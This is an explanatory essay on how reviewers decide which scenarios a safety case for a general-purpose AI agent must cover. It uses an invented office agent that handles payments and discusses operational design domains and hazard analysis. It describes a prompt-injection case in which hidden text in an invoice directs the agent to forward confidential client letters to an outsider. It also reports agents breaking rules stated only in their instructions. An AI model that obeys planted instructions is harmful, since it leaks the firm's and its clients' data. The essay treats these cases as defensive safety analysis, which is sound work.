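# How reviewers decide which scenarios an AI safety case must cover

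## What an AI safety case is and who decides its scope

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil producers and railways followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a regulator can set the safety goal, but the company that builds and runs the plant is best placed to work out how to reach it, and that a fixed rulebook tends to lag behind a fast-changing industry. The company therefore writes its own argument, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it.

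AI developers and governments have more recently begun to consider safety cases for AI. General-purpose agents are a particularly awkward subject for a safety case. Such an agent is an AI model joined to tools, such as a browser, a code runner or email, and it carries out many kinds of task with little supervision. For example, a software company might build an office agent that can read and send email, browse the web, run code and prepare payments, and sell it to any business that wants one. A florist may use it to chase unpaid invoices, while a law firm may give it access to twenty years of confidential letters. The company cannot test every job at every customer, so someone has to decide before release which scenarios the safety case must address. A scenario describes who uses the agent, with what tools and permissions, in what surroundings, and what goes wrong.

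### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break an objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert judgements or the report of a red team (people or programs that deliberately search for ways a system can fail or be misused). The scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds.

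An objective concerns an outcome, so a developer cannot meet it by showing that it ran the best available tests. The developer also bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

The sketch in the paper uses what its authors call an inability argument. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Below that come claims that the system stays under a red line for each of several dangerous capabilities, and below those come the test results. For the office agent, a small part of the tree might look like this, with invented numbers:

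- The agent is safe enough with a customer's money: of the payments it handles, no more than one in 10,000 goes to the wrong party.
  - The agent prepares a wrong payment no more than once in 1,000. (Evidence: tests on a set of past invoices.)
  - Staff who approve payments miss no more than one wrong payment in 20. (Evidence: a trial in which the company planted errors.)
  - The agent has no way to move money except by preparing a payment for approval. (Evidence: a check of its permissions.)

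Multiply the first two rates and you get one wrong payment in 20,000, which is inside the limit. But the second rate has to be the rate at which staff miss *the agent's own* mistakes. Suppose the company planted typing errors in its trial, while the agent's real mistakes come mostly from forged invoices. A forgery good enough to deceive the agent may well deceive the clerk too. If clerks miss half of those, the overall rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit. (Engineers call this a common cause failure: one underlying problem defeats several safeguards at once.)

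The third claim can fail just as easily. It is true on the day of the permissions check, but it becomes false as soon as a customer saves the bank password in a folder that the code runner can open. Every claim in the tree needs a stated scope because a change in conditions can make it false even when the evidence for it was sound.

Buhl and colleagues want the scope to include a detailed description of the system and how people will get access to it. It should also specify which later changes, such as further tuning of the model or opening access to more users, the safety case already covers and which would require a new one. They also want it to include an expiry date, the assumptions (for instance, that a safeguard withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round it), and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. The developer may also have to explain how it will prevent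 an excluded use. For example, if the office agent's manual says "not for payroll" but the agent will still run payroll, a reviewer has good reason to ask about that use.

The value of a completed safety case is disputed. Habli and colleagues concede that the method can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found, and that critics point to a lack of robust evidence that it works as a way of regulating. The method is even less established for frontier AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK's AI Security Institute, that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. They do not know, for example, how far evaluation results generalise, which matters a great deal for an agent that will work in thousands of different offices.

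### Upstream and downstream safety

Part of the difficulty is that developers test the model most heavily, while customers use systems built around it. The same model may run in a plain chat window, in the office agent, and in a version of the office agent that a customer has connected to its own stock database. Permissions, users and surrounding software also differ between customers. Even counting only which tools are switched on, the office agent's four tools allow 16 combinations, and ten tools would allow 1,024. The combinations matter because some failures need more than one tool. An instruction hidden in a web page does little harm through an agent that can only browse, but more through one that can also send email and prepare payments.

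In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two approaches to AI safety. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, in which analysts assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context is its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to work safely. Frontier developers mostly practice upstream safety. They assess what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading human control, largely without reference to any particular application.

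Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force and take great care over its control software. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before anyone starts work on it. An analysis that ignored where the robot is used would miss these differences.

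Car engineers have tried to analyse a component once for all its uses, an approach they call "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues report from experience with an electric motor that this took more effort than analysing one actual design, because the analyst has to work through every possible arrangement. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. An office agent has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

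The downstream view makes upstream test results hard to interpret as statements about risk. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, whereas evaluations of AI models have found jailbreaks succeeding tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is intolerable depends on what a successful jailbreak leads to, which depends on the application. Habli and colleagues go further, arguing that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Even in the standard example, where a model helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, harm requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to act on the advice.

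This seems right, but upstream testing is still necessary. The developer of a widely released model cannot see most of its applications, and some harms are so severe that it would be reckless to leave preventing them to whoever builds the last layer of software. The office agent needs both kinds of work. The company can learn from upstream tests that the model tends to follow instructions planted in documents, but only through downstream analysis can it learn what happens when the document is an invoice, the agent has access to the bank, and the clerk is in a hurry.

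A developer can also make a safety case easier to argue by narrowing its scope. In the 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general-purpose system individually, and suggest that safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release. The maker of the office agent could restrict it to approved plug-ins and to firms where a second person releases every payment. This would make the safety argument much stronger but reduce the agent's market. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial interest in wide scopes, and that society has an interest too, since a wider scope permits more beneficial uses.

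### Who reviews, and what they can demand

A reviewer is anyone who judges a safety case before release. Usually the developer writes the case, the reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, acts on the result. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. As of late 2026, neither the British nor the American government has an equivalent power over frontier AI.

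**Internal reviewers** have the best access. A company can let them see the model, the test records and the product plans at any stage, including before training starts. Buhl and colleagues propose that one team write the safety case, a separate team review it, and senior management decide. They also note that an ethics board is more independent than the company's own safety team, but is likely to have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models. The company writes the rules that determine what internal reviewers can demand and whether they can veto a release.

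**Government institutes** depend largely on companies' goodwill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release but has no legal power to make companies hand them over. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading labs not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had finished reviewing them, as recounted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI got its access back after 17 days. In November, a House of Commons inquiry found ten gaps in the British arrangements. They include the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, of safety evidence before release, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

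The American scheme is also voluntary, and narrower. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that crosses a classified threshold, before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), although Conner calls the resulting system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not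 published it in October, so outsiders could not tell which models or scenarios it covered. Because the process was built around cyber capabilities, it would presumably not consider whether a model pays forged invoices.

Independence is also in some doubt. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing body, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

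**The EU AI Office**, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has a firmer legal basis. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. However, developers do not need the Office's approval to release a model.

**Outside assessors** are private or non-profit organisations that get what the developer agrees to give them. They can supply evidence, check a particular point, such as by repeating an evaluation, or review the whole safety case. Buhl and colleagues also mention a stronger role, in which a third party writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the regulator reads it alongside the safety case.

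The terms of access also affect what the public learns. On November 30, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Prime Minister's reply did not address the redactions, but he proposed independent experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". In the United States, a government task force and company leaders agreed on December 3 to an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding.

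The developer writes the safety case, so it makes the first and usually the decisive choice of scope. Governments examine the parts that concern them. Customers then decide much of the rest, often without knowing it, when they connect a new tool or give the agent broader permissions.

### Three kinds of gap

A scenario can escape a safety case in different ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A safety case can miss a scenario because nobody listed it. Suppose the office agent sends a firm's own invoices with the wrong bank details, and the firm's customers pay a stranger. The claim tree above covers only payments that the agent handles for the firm, so every claim in it could be true and the firm could still lose its money. The mistake is in the step from "safe enough with a customer's money" to "few misdirected payments", and further testing of the three lower claims would not expose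 it.

The company's engineers wrote down that the agent might run malicious code from a web page. They meant to build a test for this but ran out of time before release.

The safety case includes a result for this scenario, but the test conditions were unrepresentative. The clerks in the approval trial checked thirty payments each and knew that the company was watching. A clerk at a real customer may approve six hundred on a Friday afternoon.

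Reviewers need different information to find each of these problems. The documents may be enough to reveal an untested scenario, because the reviewer can compare the list of scenarios with the list of tests. To catch an unrepresentative test, the reviewer has to know how the developer ran it and how customers work. An institute that receives only the model can repeat the developer's capability tests, but it cannot judge the approval trial without the approval screen, the permissions and some idea of a clerk's working day. The reviewer has to find an unlisted scenario from a source outside the safety case, which may contain good evidence for everything on its list.

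## Describing the conditions in which an agent is meant to operate

The operational design domain (ODD), a concept from automated driving, is the most developed way of describing the conditions that a safety case covers. Under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, an ODD includes the weather, the place, the time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. For example, an automated system for motorway driving might have an ODD of divided motorways, in daylight and without snow, at up to 100 km/h.

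### Attributes, values and the edge of the domain

Each attribute in an operational design domain (ODD) has permitted values, so that someone can check whether the system is inside the domain. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, traces the limits to two causes. The car may not perceive its surroundings well enough, for example when low sun shines into a camera, or it may not be able to act reliably, for example when ice lengthens its stopping distance. The developer then has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside.

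Attributes also depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of attributes and ranges the taxonomy of a domain, and the relations between them its ontology. The motorway pilot may be safe at 100 km/h on a dry road but only at 60 km/h in heavy rain. A list of separate ranges would permit 100 km/h in heavy rain too.

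Aviation and railways have also adopted the idea. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a German specification from 2025 defines the ODD for AI on railways. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, show how a specified range can be wrong. Suppose designers specify a machine-learning system for take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service.

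Published lists of driving attributes help to prevent such omissions, and they overlap a good deal, but Hawkins notes that none of them guarantees completeness. Engineers also disagree on what an ODD is. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, which range from everything a car can meet on the road to the domain in which it can operate safely. A reviewer should find out which definition a developer is using, because the narrow one assumes what the safety case has to prove.

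### From a domain to scenarios: the York procedure

Knowing an agent's operating domain is not enough to know what can happen there. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), sets out a procedure for working that out from the domain. The guidance comes from the University of York, and its examples are machines such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and insulin pumps.

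The analysts begin with the system's autonomous capabilities, meaning the tasks it performs without human control. If a robot carries parcels around an office but relies on people to load it, for example, the analysts have to record that.

Next, the analysts build an operational domain model, which is York's version of the ODD for autonomous systems of any kind. It covers everything in the surroundings that the system may have to deal with, including things unrelated to its task. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. If the model contains only "doors", the analysts may overlook that a laser scanner cannot detect a glass one. If it contains only "people", it does not distinguish adults from children. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, which can soon become unmanageable.

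Osborne and Hawkins start with a rough model of the operating environment and add detail only when a design decision or a safety analysis shows that it matters. For an office robot at their own university, they began with little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Through further analysis, they identified three objects that might be hard to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every lighting condition. The team therefore specified which sensors the robot needs in the dark. They also worked out which combinations of faults and lighting should put the robot into a "reduced" domain, where it works under tighter restrictions.

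Once they have the model, the analysts describe operating scenarios. Each is a sequence of actions and events, such as a robot and a person approaching the same blind corner from opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. The list will miss some scenarios within the domain, and the safety case provides no assurance about those. To limit these omissions, the guidance recommends simulation, comparison with field data from systems already in operation, and review by experienced people with different backgrounds.

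The analysts then break each scenario into steps and pick out the points at which the system has to decide something. For each decision they write down the real situation, the system's own estimate of the situation, and the options open to it. For the office agent, one decision point comes when an invoice from a known supplier arrives with new bank details:

| Real situation | Agent's estimate | Agent's action | Outcome |
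|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has changed banks | Genuine | Prepares the payment | Safe |
| The supplier has changed banks | Forged | Holds the payment and asks a clerk | Payment may be late |
| A fraudster has changed the details | Genuine | Prepares the payment | Hazardous |
| A fraudster has changed the details | Forged | Prepares the payment anyway | Hazardous |
| A fraudster has changed the details | Forged | Holds the payment and asks a clerk | Safe if the clerk phones the supplier |

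In the fourth row the agent classifies the invoice correctly and still does the wrong thing. An analysis that looked only at how well the agent spots forgeries would miss this. (The York example is an insulin pump that registers a rise in blood sugar and keeps the infusion rate the same.)

The analyst then writes each hazardous row in the same three-part form, giving what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and its decision. Here, both hazardous rows become "the agent is processing an invoice, the bank details on it are forged, and the agent prepares the payment", because Hawkins and colleagues treat the system's mistaken estimate as a possible cause of the scenario rather than part of it. A qualified person who did not do the analysis may then check the list.

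This works well for a robot following a planned path, which has few decision points. The office agent makes up its own steps as it goes. Its developer can analyse common jobs this way, such as paying an invoice, but not jobs that customers haven't thought of yet.

### Khlaaf's categories and the case for assessing each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the ODD to AI systems in general, including models that can serve almost any purpose. (The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper, and it went up on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.) Like McDermid and colleagues, Khlaaf objects to judging a model without regard to where people will use it. She proposes five categories:

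- **Application**: the field of use, such as finance, law or health.
- **Users**: everyone with a part in the system, including people whose data it processes and any human who checks its work.
- **Vector**: the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, the model, an interface or monitoring.
- **Protected characteristics**: age, disability, race, religion and others.
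- **Assets**: what an organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

Each category becomes a column in a hazard table, next to columns for the hazard's source, description, triggering event and possible effects. One of Khlaaf's rows covers a skin-cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the user is the end user, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race and the asset is data. The effect is that the classifier is more likely to miss cancer in patients who are not white. Another column combines severity and frequency into a risk index, which the assessors recalculate after each set of safeguards. The index is the weakest part of the scheme because, as Khlaaf acknowledges, estimating how often an AI system will fail is still an open problem.

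Assessors have to consider every category in the table, even one that looks irrelevant, because doing so can reveal something new. For example, someone who has to fill in the protected characteristics column for unpaid invoices may ask whether the office agent writes harsher reminders to customers whose English is poor, a question that nothing in the claim tree for payments would lead them to ask.

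The users column is useful for a similar reason. Khlaaf adopts a list of roles that a "human in the loop" may play, such as correcting errors, slowing a process down or bearing responsibility for the result. A safety case may rely on a clerk to correct errors when the clerk has six hundred payments to approve and can only bear responsibility for the result.

Khlaaf's ODD serves a different purpose from the one in J3016, however. J3016's sets limits on operation, which a car can exceed by driving into snow. Khlaaf's entries, such as "protected characteristics" and "assets", are prompts for finding hazards and set no such limits. A developer who filled in the whole table would still have to specify which tools, users and data the agent may work with.

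Khlaaf also argues that each intended use of a general-purpose model needs its own risk assessment. She points to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle. She says it would be unproductive to assume that we must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

The comparison supports part of her conclusion. A type certificate does cover one design, but airlines can fly that design on thousands of routes, with all sorts of passengers and cargo, because the certificate comes with operating limits that hold on every route. For the office agent, this suggests assessing a bounded configuration rather than every task a customer might give it. The florist and the law firm could share an assessment if the same limits contained the risks at both. They probably would not share one for confidential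 letters, since a leak that only embarrasses the florist could ruin the law firm's client.

### An ODD for the office agent

Recent frameworks for agents set such limits mainly by stating what the agent may do. The "operating envelope" in *AI-GRACE* (2026) specifies permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts, data, tools and counterparties involved, how long the mandate lasts, and when the agent must refer a matter to a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ODD only for the business setting, such as the use case, the customers and the jurisdiction. It separately describes the agent's degree of autonomy, permitted actions and safeguards. This division is a matter of convenience, and a single table is easier to read, so the table below combines these elements for a version of the office agent sold to small firms. Its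 limits are invented.

| Attribute | Permitted values | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Email, browser, code runner, payment preparation, approved plug-ins | Software |
| Permissions | May prepare payments of up to £5,000 to approved suppliers; may not release them | Software, provided the agent cannot obtain other credentials |
| Data | Invoices, stock records and business email; no medical or payroll records | Partly software: it can block folders, but may not recognise payroll data pasted into an email |
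| Users | Employees who know the firm's payment rules | Partly software: it can check a login, but not what the person knows |
| Tasks | Routine office administration; no payroll, legal advice or medical advice | Terms of use only |
| Run length | At most two hours or 200 tool calls per job | Software |
| Other agents | None may give the agent instructions | Partly software: it can block direct connections, but another firm's agent can still send an email |
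| Human checking | A second person compares each payment with its invoice before releasing it | Partly software: it can demand a second login, but cannot make anyone read the invoice |

Reviewers should spend the most time on the last column. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many of an agent's rules ordinary code can enforce. They found 126 rules governing agent behaviour among those written for customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks such as "reject this cancellation if the passenger has already flown". A language model wrote the medical rules, so hospitals might well want different ones. When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke code-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks.

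The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps, and judgements that need common sense. The "tasks" row belongs to the last group. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, the office agent could refuse to prepare any payment to an account on the staff register. This would stop most payroll runs, but it would also block the refund of a train fare, and it would not stop the agent from calculating everyone's wages.

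Even a limit marked "software" needs checking against the running system. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose login also lets it write. They also classify an agent as needing human approval only if the logs show that people take time before approving its actions and sometimes edit or reject them. If people approve everything without scrutiny, the agent counts as one level more autonomous, whatever its settings.

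The ODD must also specify what the agent does when it reaches a limit. The comparison with driving is less helpful here, because a car can usually stop safely. Suppose the office agent emails a supplier to say that payment is on its way, then hits the two-hour limit before it has prepared the payment. If it stops there, the supplier has a false promise, and the agent cannot recall the email. A better design would have the agent report unfinished jobs to a named employee, and perhaps hold messages to outsiders until the rest of the job is done. For agents that work without approval, Hsu and colleagues ask for evidence on this point, including whether the agents can limit damage and roll back changes.

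The eight limits above also leave a gap. An approved supplier's invoice could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's client letters to an outside address. An agent that followed it would be using a permitted tool on permitted data, for an authorised user, well within two hours, and nobody would check because no payment is involved. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for a case like this, which falls inside the domain as written but would fall outside if the domain included a missing attribute. Here the missing attribute is who wrote the text that the agent reads. Adding it helps only in part, because software can label text that comes from outside the firm but cannot guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in it.

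### The domain that the model has learned

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a more fundamental objection. People define an ODD by the differences they notice, such as fog, road markings or pedestrians. A machine-learning model processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may have quite different boundaries. Their example is an image-recognition system that classified street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which the car's software kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle.

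For ordinary equipment, they argue, a human description is good enough. Engineers can build a part to work within a certain temperature range and fit a sensor that detects when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers do. With machine learning, refining the description or adding training data will fill some gaps but leave the mismatch in place. These improvements may also give the developer false confidence.

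Their remedy is to use the human description to design and train the model, and then to "interrogate" the model to find out where it works. Engineers use the gaps between the described domain and the learned one in the safety analysis. They can then build monitors for those particular gaps instead of assuming that whatever is hard for people, such as rain, will be hard for the model. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and they had no better way to deal with it, partly because retraining can change the learned domain and invalidate earlier analysis.

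Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use, and the gaps may vary over time and with the input. This seems even harder for a language model. Two invoices for the same amount from the same supplier look alike to a clerk, but the agent might handle one correctly and misread the other because of its layout, length or a phrase in the small print. Nobody writing an ODD would think of these differences.

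Ryan and McDermid's objection matters less for limits on access, since a login that cannot release payments will stop the agent from releasing them whatever the model has learned. It applies to attributes that describe inputs and tasks, such as "invoices" or "routine administration", where a developer tests part of a category and infers good performance across all of it. For those attributes, a reviewer should ask how the developer chose the test examples and whether anyone looked for failures that follow patterns a person would not think of.

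### Can a product sold for any task have an ODD?

Developers can make an agent's operating conditions easier to describe by selling a narrower product. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that analysts can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and the place where it works. For example, a medical-advice system has no need to ask its underlying model how to make chemical weapons, and its designers can make sure that it can't. It is also easier to write checkable rules for a narrow product, such as "never cancel a flight that has departed." Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents and found checkable rules for the agent as a whole in only five of the 25 sets for agents with a fixed range of tasks, and in none of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents. This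 is evidence about what researchers have written rather than what is possible.

Developers who want to keep the product general can limit permissions instead of tasks. Hsu and colleagues discuss platforms on which bank employees build their own agents, as 20,000 employees are doing at BNY. They consider a single description of such a platform too broad to be useful, because its domain is open by design. They instead propose limits on every agent on the platform: a maximum level of autonomy, a list of actions that software makes unavailable, and a barrier around each agent's data. Testers then try to get past these limits, and a single success refutes the claim that the limits hold.

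This is probably the most useful of the replies for the office agent, since the developer can test a ceiling without knowing what customers will do beneath it. It leaves a large gap, though, because a ceiling shows that the agent is contained but, according to Hsu and colleagues, nothing about whether its work is good. For example, an agent that may send email can send a confidential letter to the wrong person without exceeding any permission.

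Micro-ODDs address some of what the ceiling leaves open. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, engineers divide a car's domain into small parts and give each its own simple, well-tested backup. Radar with emergency braking might suit driving in traffic, while looking further ahead with cameras and reducing speed would be better on a fast road. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching backup. The office agent could similarly have separate sets of checks for paying invoices, answering customers and running code, each with its own tests.

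This depends on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think that a car's detector has a fairly simple task, which conventional software might manage. An office agent's detector would have to interpret language to recognise what a job is about, so it would probably be another AI model, with a learned domain of its own. A single job can also involve several kinds of work. A request to "sort out the Henderson account" might start with reading emails, continue with a script that compares spreadsheets, and end in a refund. It would be safer to select the checks by the action the agent is about to take, which software can detect, than by the purpose of the job. The developer could then apply the invoice checks to every payment, regardless of how the agent came to prepare it.

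The last approach is to infer the domain from records of use. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point with a smooth hump of "affinity" around it. Affinity is close to 1 near the point and falls towards 0 further away. The affinities α₁ to α_N of a new condition *x* to the N anchor points combine as follows:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

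If two recorded conditions lie nearby, with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest are far away, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition belongs to the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-back records, so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of conditions like those recorded. If the developer also has examples of conditions outside the domain, the method shrinks the humps near those examples until the examples' totals fall below a set limit.

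This method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true domain. But it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

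So the method was cautious, as a safety tool should be. Its main limitation, according to Christensen and colleagues, is that it finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If most pilot customers let clerks release payments without opening the invoice, a domain inferred from their records would include that habit as normal. The method also needs conditions expressed as numbers, which is easy for speed and altitude but hard for "who wrote this email". Before the first release, a developer has records only from trials or older products.

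Usage records may be more valuable as a check on an ODD that people have written. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that car engineers distinguish the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the system actually meets. Designers should bring the two as close together as they can and make sure the system switches off outside its ODD. A pilot with twenty firms would give the maker of the office agent early evidence of how the two differ. If five of the firms ran payroll through the agent despite the manual, the maker would have to block that use or include it in the safety case.

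## Deriving scenarios by hazard analysis

An operational design domain sets out where an agent may work, but not what could go wrong there. In the York procedure, analysts look for what could go wrong by examining the autonomous system's decisions. Engineers also use a broader family of methods, called hazard analysis, to examine the people, software and rules around the system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) note in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* that more than 100 such methods exist, though analysts regularly use only a few. Four of the best known start the search in different places, and the starting point strongly affects which scenarios analysts think of.

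### Four places to start

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, write down how each might fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system. They also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. For the office agent, an entry might read "the invoice reader gets one digit of an account number wrong", with scores of 4, 2 and 3 on five-point scales and a priority of 24 out of a possible 125. FMEA suits equipment that breaks. Software more often does the wrong thing without breaking, and engineers have extended FMEA to cover this. But as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, it still considers only one cause of an effect at a time.

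Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, such as "the firm pays a fraudster", and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR, until the events at the bottom need no further explanation. The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of bottom-level events that bring about the top one. In this example, the agent accepting a forged invoice and the manager missing the forgery together form one cut set. A thief getting hold of the manager's bank login is a cut set by itself, and it deserves attention first, other things being equal, because no further safeguard would stop the payment.

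A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the design as written. A team of five or six people with different expertise takes each part of the design and uses guide words, such as "no", "more" and "other than", to imagine departures from it. Suppose an agent is designed to send one reminder a week to each customer with an overdue invoice. With "no", the team would imagine that the reminder never goes out, and with "more", that forty go out in one night. "Other than" might lead someone to ask whether a reminder could contain another customer's balance.

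System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts from the commands that control a system and the feedback that controllers receive. Leveson's premise is that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact unsafely. Analysts therefore diagram who or what controls each part of the system and look for ways that control could be inadequate.

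Each method could miss the scenario from the previous section in which hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to forward client letters to an outsider. An FMEA of the components may have no row for it, because the email tool and the file store both work. It will appear in a fault tree only if someone puts "client letters reach an outsider" at the top and then thinks of invoices as a cause. A HAZOP team might find it through the guide word "other than", provided the design describes what the agent should do with an invoice. In STPA, the analysts would have to draw everyone who can give the agent instructions, and they might or might not notice that whoever writes an invoice is one of them.

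### The four steps of STPA

The definitions here follow the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas, which Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*.

1. The analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint, meaning something that the system must always do or never do.
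2. They draw the control structure. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
3. They go through every control action and look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or lets it last too long or stop too soon.
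4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. These also cover cases in which the controller gives the right command but the system carries it out badly or not at all.

Each item links to one from an earlier step, so a reviewer can trace any cause back to the loss it could lead to. Analysts using Khlaaf's hazard table work through categories such as users and assets, whereas those using STPA consider each command in turn.

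### One approval, worked through

In the version of the office agent sold to small firms, the agent prepares payments and a manager approves them. Two possible losses are that the firm's money goes to the wrong party (L1) and that a supplier stops deliveries because the firm has not paid (L2). The corresponding hazards are that the bank has received an instruction to pay the wrong account (H1) and that a correct invoice is still unpaid after its due date (H2). Neither hazard is a loss yet, since the bank may recall the money in time and the supplier may be willing to wait. But the firm controls neither the bank nor the supplier, so it has to prevent the hazards.

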